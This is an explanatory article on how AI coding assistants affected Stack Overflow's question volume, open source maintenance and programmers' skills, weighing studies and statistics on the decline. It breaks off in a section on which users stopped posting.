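# How AI coding assistants affect open source, public programming knowledge and programmers' skills

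## The shared resources behind AI coding assistants

An AI coding assistant is an AI system that writes, explains or repairs computer code at a person's request. The companies that make these assistants trained them partly on open source code and years of public questions and answers about how to get software working, all of which programmers had published for anyone to use. Programmers now bring the assistants many of the problems they once brought to each other. This has raised worries that the body of public code and answers will stop growing, and that people will stop learning to program well enough to judge what the assistants produce.

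### How programmers shared what they knew

Before 2022, the main public place to ask a programming question was Stack Overflow, a website that Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched in September 2008. Spolsky explained the design in *Stack Overflow Launches* (2008), on the blog Joel on Software. One person posts a question, others post answers, and readers vote on the answers. The asker can mark one answer as accepted, which puts it at the top, and the rest are sorted by votes. Since answers don't appear in the order they were posted, a conversation carried on through them soon stops making sense. Spolsky considered this an advantage, because people who wanted to improve an answer could edit it instead of replying. Contributors earn a public score called reputation, with 10 points for an upvote and 15 for an accepted answer, and a higher score unlocks more privileges on the site.

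The error message "module 'tensorflow' has no attribute 'Session'" appears when somebody runs old code for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, on version 2, which dropped the Session command in 2019. Without an AI assistant, a programmer would paste the message into a search engine and find a Stack Overflow thread where someone had already reported the same problem. The accepted answer might recommend going back to the previous version of the library, and a comment added a year later might warn that the previous version will not install on recent releases of Python. Another answer might give the command's new name and move up the page as people vote for it. Readers have to work out which advice still applies, and freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, tells learners to check the dates on a thread because old answers go out of date. But the warning is public, and everyone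 who gets the error afterwards can read both the fix and the correction for free.

With an assistant, the same programmer pastes in the message, perhaps with the whole file, and gets back a corrected line in seconds. This is usually better for the programmer, because the answer fits their code and they can ask as many follow-up questions as they like. But other programmers don't see the exchange. If the fix is wrong, only one person finds out, and nobody else can add a comment later. The record stays with the company that runs the assistant. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) pointed out that only OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could learn from what users told ChatGPT.

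The loss is easy to overstate, because most visitors to a thread presumably only read it, and the thread is still there if they use an assistant instead. Public knowledge is lost when someone leaves who would have asked a new question, answered one or noticed a mistake.

Code circulates in a similar way. Open source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share its source code. Programmers mostly get it as packages, which are ready-made components for tasks such as reading dates or drawing charts. A maintainer decides what goes into an open source project and keeps it working. If an error message comes from a fault in the package and not in the user's own code, the user can file a bug report on the project's public page, describing what they did and what went wrong. Somebody then reproduces the fault and writes a correction. Unless they are the maintainer, they cannot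 change the project directly, so they send a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line against the existing code. The maintainer reads it, runs the project's tests, may ask for revisions, and then either merges the change into the project or closes the request. After the next release, everyone who updates the package gets the fix, including companies that did not know about the fault.

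Engagement is direct contact between users and a project, such as bug reports, public questions and visits to its documentation. Some maintainers also earn a return on their work through engagement.

### What a commons can run out of

*The Knowledge Commons Framework* (Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison, 2017) defines a knowledge commons as the "institutionalized community governance of the sharing and, in many cases, creation" of information, knowledge and other intellectual and cultural resources. Under this definition, a commons is an arrangement made up of a group of people, what they share, and their rules for sharing it. Open source software is one of the paper's examples, but abandoned code would not qualify, even if anyone could copy it freely. In everyday usage, the term more loosely means the shared resource itself, a body of knowledge that is open to all and that some of its users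 maintain voluntarily.

The textbook example of a commons is a village pasture, where each herder gains by adding another cow until the grass is gone. Code is different because it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. Schweik and English (2007), who interviewed open source developers, therefore conclude in *Tragedy of the FOSS Commons?* that the disaster to avoid in open source is abandonment, rather than the over-harvesting that threatens fisheries and forests. An abandoned project's bugs and security holes go unfixed, and it eventually stops working with the software around it.

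But non-rival knowledge depends on rival inputs such as time and money, as Strandburg and colleagues observe, and a maintainer who spends an hour on one pull request can't spend it on another. The writer Nadia Eghbal, in a passage that Danco (2020) quotes in *Making is Show Business now*, blamed the strain on maintainers on "excessive participation from users vying for a maintainer's attention", and explicitly not on the number of people who consume the code. Open Path's *The Case for an Institution* draws on her book *Working in Public* to make the same distinction between copies of the code, which cost almost nothing to distribute, and requests, which pile up until the maintainer finds time for them. A maintainer quoted in Fission's *Book Club*, a set of notes on the book, complained of contributors who send mistakes that a second look would have caught, since every round of correction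 takes time the maintainer could spend on other people's work.

That complaint is older than coding assistants, but they strengthen it by making a pull request much easier to write and not necessarily easier to review. The worst results are known as AI slop, which means low-quality AI-generated contributions submitted with little or no human checking. On the other hand, a maintainer who used to answer the same beginner's question every week may be glad to have an assistant answer it. Whether a fall in engagement hurts a project therefore depends on whether the project mainly loses demands on its maintainer's time or people who would have shared the work.

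### From autocomplete to agents

AI coding assistants differ greatly in how much attention they require from the programmer. Autocomplete tools came first. They propose the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts them or keeps typing. The first mainstream products reached developers in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Chat assistants followed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Programmers could now describe a problem in ordinary language, but they still had to copy the reply into their code by hand.

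A coding agent takes on a whole task, choosing packages, editing files, running the tests and trying again when they fail, and the programmer may look only at the end product. In the TensorFlow example, an agent could hit the error, fix it and move on without the programmer ever learning of it. Agents began to establish themselves in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). DORA, a research programme on how teams build and deliver software, asks about four modes of AI use in its *Survey Questions*: predictive text, chat, a "collaborative" mode for broad, coordinated changes, and an agent mode in which the AI works in the background, "possibly making changes without direct oversight".

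Vibe coding is a way of building software in which people describe the software they want to an agent and read little or none of the resulting code. Products for people who do not program, such as Lovable and Replit, brought it to a wider public in 2025. People can use agents without working this way. Of the 1,100 developers and other professionals who answered Stack Overflow's poll in April 2026, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

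By late 2026, agents can do much of the ordinary work of software development. They can write and repair code, write tests, and navigate large, unfamiliar programs. Developers use AI tools for all of these tasks, but only 20% use them to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). That low figure may reflect developers' caution more than any lack of ability in the tools, but a survey of habits cannot separate the two.

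Stack Overflow's yearly survey is the longest-running measure of how widely AI tools are used. The share of respondents who used them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Among students, it rose from 63% in 2024 to 73% in 2025. The next edition, published in October 2026, had 30,903 responses, according to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). In that edition, 83% used at least one AI tool at work, according to the training company Ardan Labs in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them daily. Stack Overflow found that 83% of respondents said they look for answers through online search and 70% through an AI. Many (64%) visit Stack Overflow less than before for simple questions, though 16% visit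 more, to check the source behind an AI's answer.

These respondents chose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, as Our World in Data points out, so frequent users of the site are more likely to be included. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. The survey now tends to miss developers who, for example, gave up on Stack Overflow for an assistant in 2023. The rise from 79% to 83% also doesn't mean much, because the 2026 survey changed the question from AI tools in the development process to AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work.

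Figures for agents vary more. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including some with AI, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and weighted the answers to resemble developers worldwide. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 59% used agents at any frequency and 37% daily, up from 31% and 14% a year earlier. The two surveys probably reached different people and defined "agent" differently, since a few months of growth can hardly explain such a wide gap.

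### How to tell the assistants' effect from everything else

Posting on Stack Overflow had been drifting down for years before ChatGPT existed, so a before-and-after comparison would blame the assistant for too much. Difference-in-differences is the usual remedy. It estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Four invented numbers are enough to show it:

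| Posts per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Site whose users can get the assistant | 1,000 | 700 |
| Similar site whose users cannot | 1,000 | 900 |

The first site lost 300 posts a week. The second lost 100 with no assistant involved. Under this method, 100 of the first site's lost posts therefore count as a loss that would have happened anyway, and the other 200 count as the assistant's effect. By this estimate, the first site would have had 900 posts a week without the assistant. It had 700, which is 22% fewer.

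Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did this with weekly posts from January 2019 to June 2023. For the unaffected group, they used two mathematics sites and the Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts of Stack Overflow. The free ChatGPT of the time was bad at advanced mathematics, and users of the Russian and Chinese sites had no official access to it. They measured posts on a roughly logarithmic scale, so differences correspond to proportional changes. The estimate was −0.17, which means about 16% fewer posts than expected from the comparison sites (1 − e^(−0.17) ≈ 0.16).

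The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the assistant. Researchers can check whether they did so before the release, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the gap week by week for the 100 weeks before it. This check cannot rule out a second event that affected only Stack Overflow at about the same time. The assistant can also affect the comparison group. Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, and if they also stopped posting, the method would underestimate the effect.

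A randomised trial does not need that assumption. The experimenter assigns the assistant at random, so with enough participants the groups differ only by chance in talent, motivation and everything else, measured or not. If a gap too large to be chance then appears between them, the assistant caused it. Such trials had already found productivity gains in programming, professional writing and customer support when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote. Trials are limited in scale, however. An experimenter can give an assistant to a few dozen programmers for an afternoon, but cannot assign ChatGPT to half of the world's websites, or to half of a generation of students for ten years. Evidence about the commons therefore comes mostly from comparisons like the one above, and trials are most useful for questions about individuals.

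### Two chains of inference

The first worry is that future models will have less good training data, meaning the text, code and records of tasks from which a model learns. Assistants answer in private, so people post less in public, which leaves less fresh human-written material for training. Future models would then be worse than they could have been, above all on languages and packages too new for the old threads to cover. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue along these lines, and add that text from models is a poor replacement for text from people. They also warn that what users tell an assistant stays private. This complicates their argument, since a company that holds the conversations may have plenty to train on even if the public does not. The worry holds only if people post less and there is no good substitute for what they used to post.

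The second chain concerns programmers' skills. Assistants do the tasks that beginners used to practise on, which could interfere with skill formation, meaning learning abilities that remain without the assistant. Experienced programmers may suffer deskilling, the loss through disuse of a skill they already had. Either effect would leave fewer people capable of human oversight, which here means judging whether AI-written software does what it should and correcting it when it does not. Developers already rely on that ability. When Stack Overflow asked in 2026 how far they trusted AI output, the most common answer, from 48%, was that they trust it when they can easily verify it. The argument fails if people learn as much with an assistant as without one, or if automated tests and other AI systems can do enough of the verifying.

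## How far Stack Overflow has declined and how much AI caused

Programmers asked 207,169 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month, and 969 in September 2026, a fall of more than 99%. But the monthly count had already dropped to 109,120 by November 2022, and ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. Nearly half of the fall therefore happened before any chat assistant could have contributed to it. How much of the rest AI caused depends on what would have happened to the site without it, and the only careful estimate of that covers the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

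### Questions per month

The counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's database. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these results from late October 2026:

| Month | New questions | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,169 | 100% |
| November 2022 | 109,120 | 53% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 8.6% |
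| December 2025 | 4,166 | 2.0% |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | 0.8% |
| July 2026 | 1,175 | 0.6% |
| August 2026 | 1,019 | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow had 808 new questions in October 2026 by the 24th, the last day in the data. At that pace, the month's total would be about 1,000. The monthly count may be levelling off, but three months are too few to tell.

According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, Stack Overflow received more than two million questions in every year from 2013 to 2017, and 1.34 million in 2022. The total then fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The site received 108,981 questions in all of 2025, fewer than in an average month of 2016. The largest percentage fall therefore came in the year when coding agents spread, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. This timing is plausible, because programmers don't need to ask about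 an error that an agent has already fixed, but yearly totals are not enough to separate the effect of agents from that of better chat assistants.

Published counts often disagree, mainly because the Data Explorer holds only questions that still exist. Users and moderators delete questions, so the count for a given month shrinks over time. For July 2026, PPC Land reported 1,442 questions in early August. A week later, Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) gave 1,304, and by late October the count was 1,175. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an older count of 25,566 for December 2024, while the October 2026 query returns 17,915. Questions from 2014 have had twelve years to be deleted, so the true fall since the peak is probably a little steeper than the table suggests.

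Deletion does not explain every difference between the counts. PPC Land reported 3,314 questions for December 2025 and 1,076 for June 2026, but the later October data show more, with 4,166 for December and 1,705 for June. Neither source explains the increase. PPC Land also found a 34% rise from June to July 2026, while the October data show a 31% fall. The 2026 counts show that the site now gets one or two thousand questions a month, but they are not reliable enough to show whether the number rose or fell from one month to the next.

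Stack Overflow received 2,910 questions in January 2026 according to PPC Land, and 2,640 according to ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026). Some figures in circulation are wrong, including the claim that the site was down to 300 questions a month in early 2026.

### Visits and the archive

The number of questions is a poor measure of how many people read the site. Stack Overflow (2023) reported that its traffic was about 5% lower on average than in 2022. The drop in April 2023 was about 14%, which the company attributed to developers trying GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. A graph that circulated in 2023 seemed to show visits falling by 35% or even 50%, but the company said it used outdated data. Google Analytics had recorded fewer visitors after the company changed how it classified its tracking cookie in May 2022, and the company had moved to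 a new version of the analytics software that September.

The company had an obvious interest in reporting a small drop. If its figure is roughly right, visits fell far less in 2023 than new questions, which fell by 41%. It is harder to say how visits have changed since. In the survey, 64% of respondents said they visit less for simple questions, but that doesn't show how many fewer visits they make.

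Programmers also use Stack Overflow without visiting it, because AI companies train models on its archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and some AI tools search the archive when they compose a reply. The company's response to the latest predictions of the site's death, a blog post of 29 October 2026 that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length, was mainly about this. The company's senior vice-president of community argued that people who make these predictions confuse a change in how developers reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. Developers may now find an answer in their programming tools that somebody first wrote on Stack Overflow. The post also promoted the company's other products, including a service for firms' internal knowledge and a trial version of an exchange where AI agents share solutions.

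None of this is about the number of new questions. The company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had made a similar argument to ITPro earlier in the year, saying that a "single Q&A chart" could not capture the business. He is right about the business. Techzine points out that fewer questions need not mean less revenue, since the company also sells a paid version to enterprises. The company can even earn more from its archive while fewer people add to it.

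New questions matter more for the knowledge commons, because an archive cannot cover software released after people stopped posting. The old TensorFlow thread will keep helping people, but if next year's version of a library breaks something else, there may be no thread about it for people or AI tools to find in the archive.

### The first six months after ChatGPT

The best-known attempt to isolate AI's effect is *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), the published version of their 2023 paper. It uses a shorter main window, from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, with 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 after. The outcome is the number of posts, questions and answers combined.

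The four comparison sites are again two for mathematics (Mathematics, at university level, and MathOverflow, for research), the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site. The regression is

log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ

where p is a site and t is a week. The term αₚ takes care of permanent differences between sites, such as Stack Overflow's much greater size. The term λₜ takes care of anything that moved all five sites in the same week, such as a holiday. Treated is 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release onwards and 0 everywhere else, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. That leaves β as the average change on Stack Overflow, relative to the other sites, after the release.

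The estimate of β was −0.163, or about 15% fewer posts. This is an average over six months in which more people were adopting ChatGPT, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated the gap for each week. It widened until late April 2023 and then settled at around 25%. The raw number of weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in half a year, after years of falling by about 7,000 a year.

The average effect on questions alone was smaller, about 10%, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Answers must therefore have fallen by more than questions. People who quote the 25% figure next to the chart of monthly questions are mixing two measures.

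Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no sign that ChatGPT had mainly taken over careless or trivial questions, which the site might have been better off without. They looked at the votes each post had received five weeks after it appeared. The share of questions with more downvotes than upvotes stayed flat, and the pattern for answers did not change either. Votes are a rough measure of quality, and they don't show whether the remaining questions became harder.

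The fall also extended to experienced users. The next table gives the estimated change by how often the author had posted before. It leaves out Segmentfault because the researchers had no data on its users' experience.

| Author's earlier posts | Change in posts relative to comparison sites |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

The small effect among first-time posters is in some doubt because Burtch, Lee and Chen, using a different method, found a sharp fall among new users. They found a drop of roughly 20% in all posts within 15 weeks.

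The results by programming language are probably the best evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline. Across 69 languages, posts tended to fall more for languages with more projects on GitHub, the main website for hosting code (a correlation of −0.45). Python and JavaScript were among the hardest hit. ChatGPT's training data included the most code in these languages, so it could presumably answer questions about them best. A problem with Stack Overflow as a whole, such as unfriendly moderators, would not obviously hit Python harder than a rarely used language.

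Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound, mainly because the comparison sites probably lost some posts to ChatGPT too. Any posts that ChatGPT wrote for users would also hide part of the loss. Weekly posts kept falling after the study, to about 30,000 by May 2024. The researchers did not extend their estimate that far because good models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

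"Lower bound" is too strong in one respect, because the estimate would also include the effect of any other problem that affected only Stack Overflow that winter. Three of the four comparison sites belong to the same company's network, Stack Exchange, so discontent with the company in general should largely cancel out, but discontent specific to Stack Overflow would still be counted.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

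The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* emphasises that the number of questions peaked in 2014. Many developers blame the subsequent decline on moderation. Moderators and experienced users can close a question that they judge to be a duplicate, too vague or off topic. Someone who has spent half an hour writing their first question may not come back after it is closed. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, of whom 49% ran into an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score.

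Other places to ask questions were also becoming more attractive. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, developers began joining programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram from around 2020 because asking there was more relaxed. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer interviewed by ITPro, now goes to GitHub Issues, where users file bug reports. Anyone with the same problem can still read a discussion on GitHub, but an answer in a chat group is much harder for an outsider to find.

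In June 2023, moderators and contributors across the Stack Exchange network went on strike, and the dispute lasted until early August. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,070 messages about the strike from the network's policy forum and interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. AI triggered the strike. After ChatGPT's release, newcomers began pasting in its answers to earn reputation quickly, and moderators banned them. On 29 May the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people for suspected AI content, and the next day it published a policy that differed from those instructions.

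But many participants dated the anger to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning. A former moderator told Wu and colleagues that the same AI problem in 2015 would probably not have led to a strike, because people still trusted the company then. Some contributors left for Codidact, a similar site under non-profit control, but it remained small. One of those who had moved said that communities fragment rather than migrate.

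The study explains well why committed volunteers gave up, but it explains less about ordinary programmers looking for help with an error, who may never have heard of Monica. The strike also came too late to explain the first drop, which already appears in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data ending in May 2023, and it was over long before the even steeper fall of 2025. It could still have done lasting damage by driving away people who answered questions. Poleg (2026), in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, treats the strike and the later changes in AI policy as breaks in the series and warns against attributing everything after 2022 to AI.

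How far could the old decline have taken the site on its own? Between March 2014 and November 2022, a period of 104 months, monthly questions fell by an average of 0.6% a month, or about 7% a year. September 2026 is another 46 months on. If the same rate had continued, the count for that month would have been

109,120 × (109,120 ÷ 207,169)^(46/104) ≈ 82,000

This may be too generous, because the decline had sped up before ChatGPT arrived. Monthly questions jumped to 182,854 in April 2020, early in the pandemic, then fell by an average of 1.7% a month to 109,120 in November 2022. At that rate, the site would have had about 51,000 questions in September 2026. Starting from a temporary peak exaggerates the trend, and a projection from the yearly totals for 2020 and 2022 gives about 58,000. The site actually had 969, after an average decline of 10% a month for almost four years.

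So the old trend cannot account for the collapse, but AI did not necessarily cause the whole difference between 51,000 and 969. The projection assumes that a site like this declines at a steady percentage. That is doubtful, because experts have less reason to visit when fewer people ask questions, and questions are less likely to be answered when fewer experts visit. At some point Stack Overflow might have begun to fall faster even without AI. The difference also includes the effects of the strike, the chat groups and everything else that happened after November 2022.

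It is also hard to say what share of the decline AI caused, because some programmers may have left only because of AI and moderation together. Suppose a programmer resented having two questions closed in 2019 but kept using the site because there was nowhere better to go, then switched to ChatGPT in 2023. She might have stayed if the moderators had been kinder, and she would have had to stay if ChatGPT hadn't existed. Both causes were necessary, so no division of the blame between them is correct. Schmalbach gave ITPro a similar account, saying that people accepted the closed questions and kept using the site until AI killed it. His account fits the numbers better than moderation alone does, since the site still received 1.34 million questions in 2022, after years of complaints.

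### Whether people stopped asking each other elsewhere

If assistants replace human help in general, other forums should have declined too. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested this on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities. They compared 26 communities where people ask for facts or procedures, on subjects such as tax, law and car repair, with 90 hobby communities of similar size, where people mostly post projects and photos. The comparison covers December 2022 to May 2023 and the same six months a year earlier, so seasonal swings cancel out.

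Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The rise could easily be chance, but the 95% confidence interval excludes any fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts could have replaced human ones while totals held steady, so Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on 274,411 posts from before ChatGPT and from 2024–25. The share of AI-written posts rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. That difference would have to be about 5 points to hide even an 8% fall, the smallest that earlier research had reported for Reddit. The detectors are imperfect, and under some of Ibrahim and Zaki's assumptions the margin of error reaches 5 points.

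They also repeated the main comparison at 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect was zero. The results averaged close to zero for the advice communities, but not for communities where people ask out of curiosity, such as "explain like I'm five". Posts in those communities had already been falling by 18% a year, so the 18% fall after ChatGPT's release is not clear evidence that people switched to ChatGPT.

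Ibrahim and Zaki use this to criticise earlier research, including the Stack Overflow study. On Reddit, different types of community drifted apart by up to 0.3 on the logarithmic scale in one year with no event to cause it, which is more than most published estimates of ChatGPT's effect. The Stack Overflow estimate held up when adjusted for each site's own trend, but the criticism is still a good reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure of 25%. Such drift explains much less of the later decline. If Stack Overflow had drifted downwards by 0.3 every year from November 2022, it would still have had about 35,000 questions in September 2026.

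The Reddit study is also less about programmers than its title suggests. Only three of the 26 advice communities are about programming, and the main comparison stops six months after ChatGPT's release. A second comparison, with 2024 and 2025, shows a 24% rise in posts. But during that period Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and launched AI summaries in its search results, and either could have changed how many people reached the site. An older study by Burtch and colleagues is more relevant to programmers. It found no early decline in Reddit's developer communities while Stack Overflow was losing posts.

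This suggests that, at least early on, ChatGPT drew programmers away from one kind of forum more than from talking to each other. Stack Overflow's format suits questions with a single correct answer, which are also the easiest to give to an AI model. Ibrahim and Zaki also point to its strict rules, since someone unsure whether a question is acceptable can avoid the risk by asking a model. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people, recruited partly through Reddit and its Chinese counterpart Zhihu. Respondents relied on AI for convenience but still went to online communities with complicated or ambiguous questions, or when they needed an answer they could trust.

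## Which questions and which experts have left

When someone asks an assistant instead of posting, how much the public loses depends on the question. Another post about the TensorFlow error for the missing Session command would duplicate earlier ones and add almost nothing to the site, except perhaps a new wording that helps the next person's search. Some new questions are easy. When a library renames a command, anyone who follows the library can answer the first question about it in one line, and thousands of people may later read that line. A hard new question might concern a program that corrupts its data only when two servers write at the same moment. An expert may need days to find the cause, and perhaps only a few dozen people will ever need the answer, but they probably won't find it anywhere else.

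An easy question can add more to public programming knowledge than a hard one. Losing duplicate questions would do the least harm, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates make up only about 3% of posts. Even if many duplicates go unmarked, there are far too few to explain the decline in posts.

### Easy questions fell fastest

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study of what people still ask. It analyses 2,272,334 questions about 30 programming languages, posted between November 2020 and November 2025. Its figures on difficulty cover only Python, the language with the most questions.

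Four trained people labelled 324 questions as basic, intermediate or advanced. All four agreed on 124, and the researchers used those to check an AI model's labels. The model then labelled 54,600 Python questions, 30 chosen at random for each day of the study.

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% |

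The columns don't add up to exactly 100%, probably because some of the published figures are averages and others cover a single week.

The levels are hard to tell apart. Four people agreed on fewer than half of the questions, and the model was compared with them only on the clear cases. A different AI model produced similar trends, which lends the result some support, but both models could make the same mistake. For example, both might overrate the sophistication of a question that somebody drafted with an assistant.

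Han and colleagues also calculated the cyclomatic complexity of the code in each question, a measure based on the number of points where a program can take different paths, such as loops and "if" statements. In the 13 languages with enough code to analyse, complexity ended up about 4.9% above its earlier trend. This increase is small compared with that in the share of advanced questions, which more than tripled. The two results are compatible because a question can be hard without extra branches in its code, but almost all the evidence for a large shift comes from the AI labels.

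Han and colleagues also tested whether the drop in questions was mainly in subjects that AI models' training data covers well. They could not see that data, so they used the number of questions on a subject before ChatGPT's release as a stand-in, which they called "data availability". They classed the most common fifth of subjects as data-rich, including loops and NumPy (a library for calculations on tables of numbers), and the least common fifth as data-scarce, including Kafka (a system for moving streams of data between programs). The data-rich subjects' share of questions fell and the data-scarce subjects' share rose, whether the researchers grouped questions by their wording or by the tags that users attach to them.

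Some of this could happen without AI, because subjects chosen for being unusually common or rare tend to drift back towards the average. Han and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis on 2019 to 2022, and found no similar shift. But some rare subjects simply became popular. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface grew from 0.008% of the total to 0.150%, which reflects the number of people building on OpenAI's models more than what those models can answer.

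Combining the two measures, they conclude that the loss of easy questions was almost entirely within data-rich subjects, while hard questions gained share everywhere. The next table gives the change in weekly trend after ChatGPT's release, in percentage points per week.

| Difficulty | Data-rich tags | Data-scarce tags |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.13 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Intermediate | −0.14 | −0.09 (not significant) |
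| Advanced | +0.26 | +0.24 |

These numbers don't support the conclusion very well. The estimates for basic questions are nearly the same in both columns. The main difference is that the data-scarce estimates are less certain, presumably because the rarest fifth of tags accounts for only about 0.2% of all tagging. If the share of advanced questions rises, the combined share of the other two categories has to fall. The table is consistent with the share of basic questions falling at about the same rate in both groups.

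The comparison between languages is more convincing. All 30 languages lost questions, and those with more questions before ChatGPT generally lost them faster, although earlier question numbers explain only about a quarter of the variation. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, had already found a similar pattern in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Questions about Python and Pandas, a Python library for data tables, fell sharply, while questions about Docker and Amazon's cloud services fell much less. They suggest that answers about Docker and cloud services often depend on a company's own set-up, which ChatGPT had no access to.

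*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), an earlier study of difficulty, got a different result for the hardest questions. It compares the first six months after ChatGPT's release with the year before. Medium questions gained share from easy ones, but hard questions showed no clear change. The researchers had trained their classifier on 2,360 exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Its "hard" exercises are mostly puzzles about algorithms, which differ from practical problems such as a cloud server that won't start. The classifier scored very well on held-out exercises, but each exercise appeared in the data four times, with solutions in four languages. Unless the researchers kept those versions together when they split the data, the training set contained near copies of many test items.

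The dates could also explain the difference. The free ChatGPT of early 2023 could answer many beginners' questions but not much beyond them. By late 2025 the models were far better, and in Han and colleagues' data intermediate questions had also declined a lot.

### A larger share of a much smaller total

These difficulty figures are shares, and the share of hard questions can rise while their number falls. Suppose a site goes from 100 questions a day, 15 of them hard, to 10 a day, 6 of them hard. The share of hard questions rises from 15% to 60%, but the site gets 9 fewer of them a day.

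Something like this happened on Stack Overflow. In Han and colleagues' data, the share of advanced questions grew about 3.6 times (53.8 ÷ 15). Their number would therefore have held steady if the site had kept about 28% of its questions (1 ÷ 3.6). But between November 2022 and December 2025, the monthly count fell from 109,120 to 4,166, or 3.8% of its earlier level. If the Python shares roughly apply to the whole site, the number of advanced questions went from

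109,120 × 0.15 ≈ 16,400 a month to 4,166 × 0.538 ≈ 2,200 a month,

a fall of 86%. Basic questions fell by about 99% on the same assumption.

Han and colleagues' own estimate of volume implies a smaller loss. Across the 30 languages, the number of questions ended up about 80% below the level projected from the earlier trend, which was already declining. With 20% of the expected questions and 3.6 times the share of advanced ones, there would be about 28% fewer advanced questions than expected. The size of the loss depends heavily on the benchmark, but hard questions became scarcer under both.

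The kinds of questions that have left matter for the hopeful view that assistants take over routine work and free people for harder problems. In *From Mundane to Meaningful*, Gallea (2023) used ChatGPT's release to study how programmers solve problems. He saw potential for large productivity gains, and also open questions about how people share knowledge. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* argues that the community still matters because the remaining questions are more difficult.

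The best support for this view comes from Neha Sharma and Simin Li, because they measured the number of questions as well as the shares. Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes their analysis of about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They called a question novel if its combination of tags had never appeared before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total. For a while, the number of novel questions rose as well as their share, with the site gaining about one for every six familiar questions it lost.

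New tags are an imperfect sign of new knowledge. If a library renames a command, the first question about it may carry the same tags as thousands of earlier questions, so Sharma and Li would count it as familiar. A trivial question about two obscure tools would count as novel.

The gain did not last. If a rise of 1,672 questions was 3.9%, there were about 43,000 novel questions a month beforehand. Even if all 4,166 questions asked in December 2025 were novel, that would be a fall of 90%. Programmers are publishing far fewer hard problems on Stack Overflow, though they may be solving more of them than ever with the time they save.

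### Newcomers stopped asking and experts stopped answering

Researchers disagree about which users left. Burtch and colleagues concluded that mainly newer users did. They compared the period from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with the same months a year earlier, and found that the average age of the accounts posting questions rose steadily after ChatGPT's release. Questions also contained more words of six letters or more, which they used as a rough sign of complexity.

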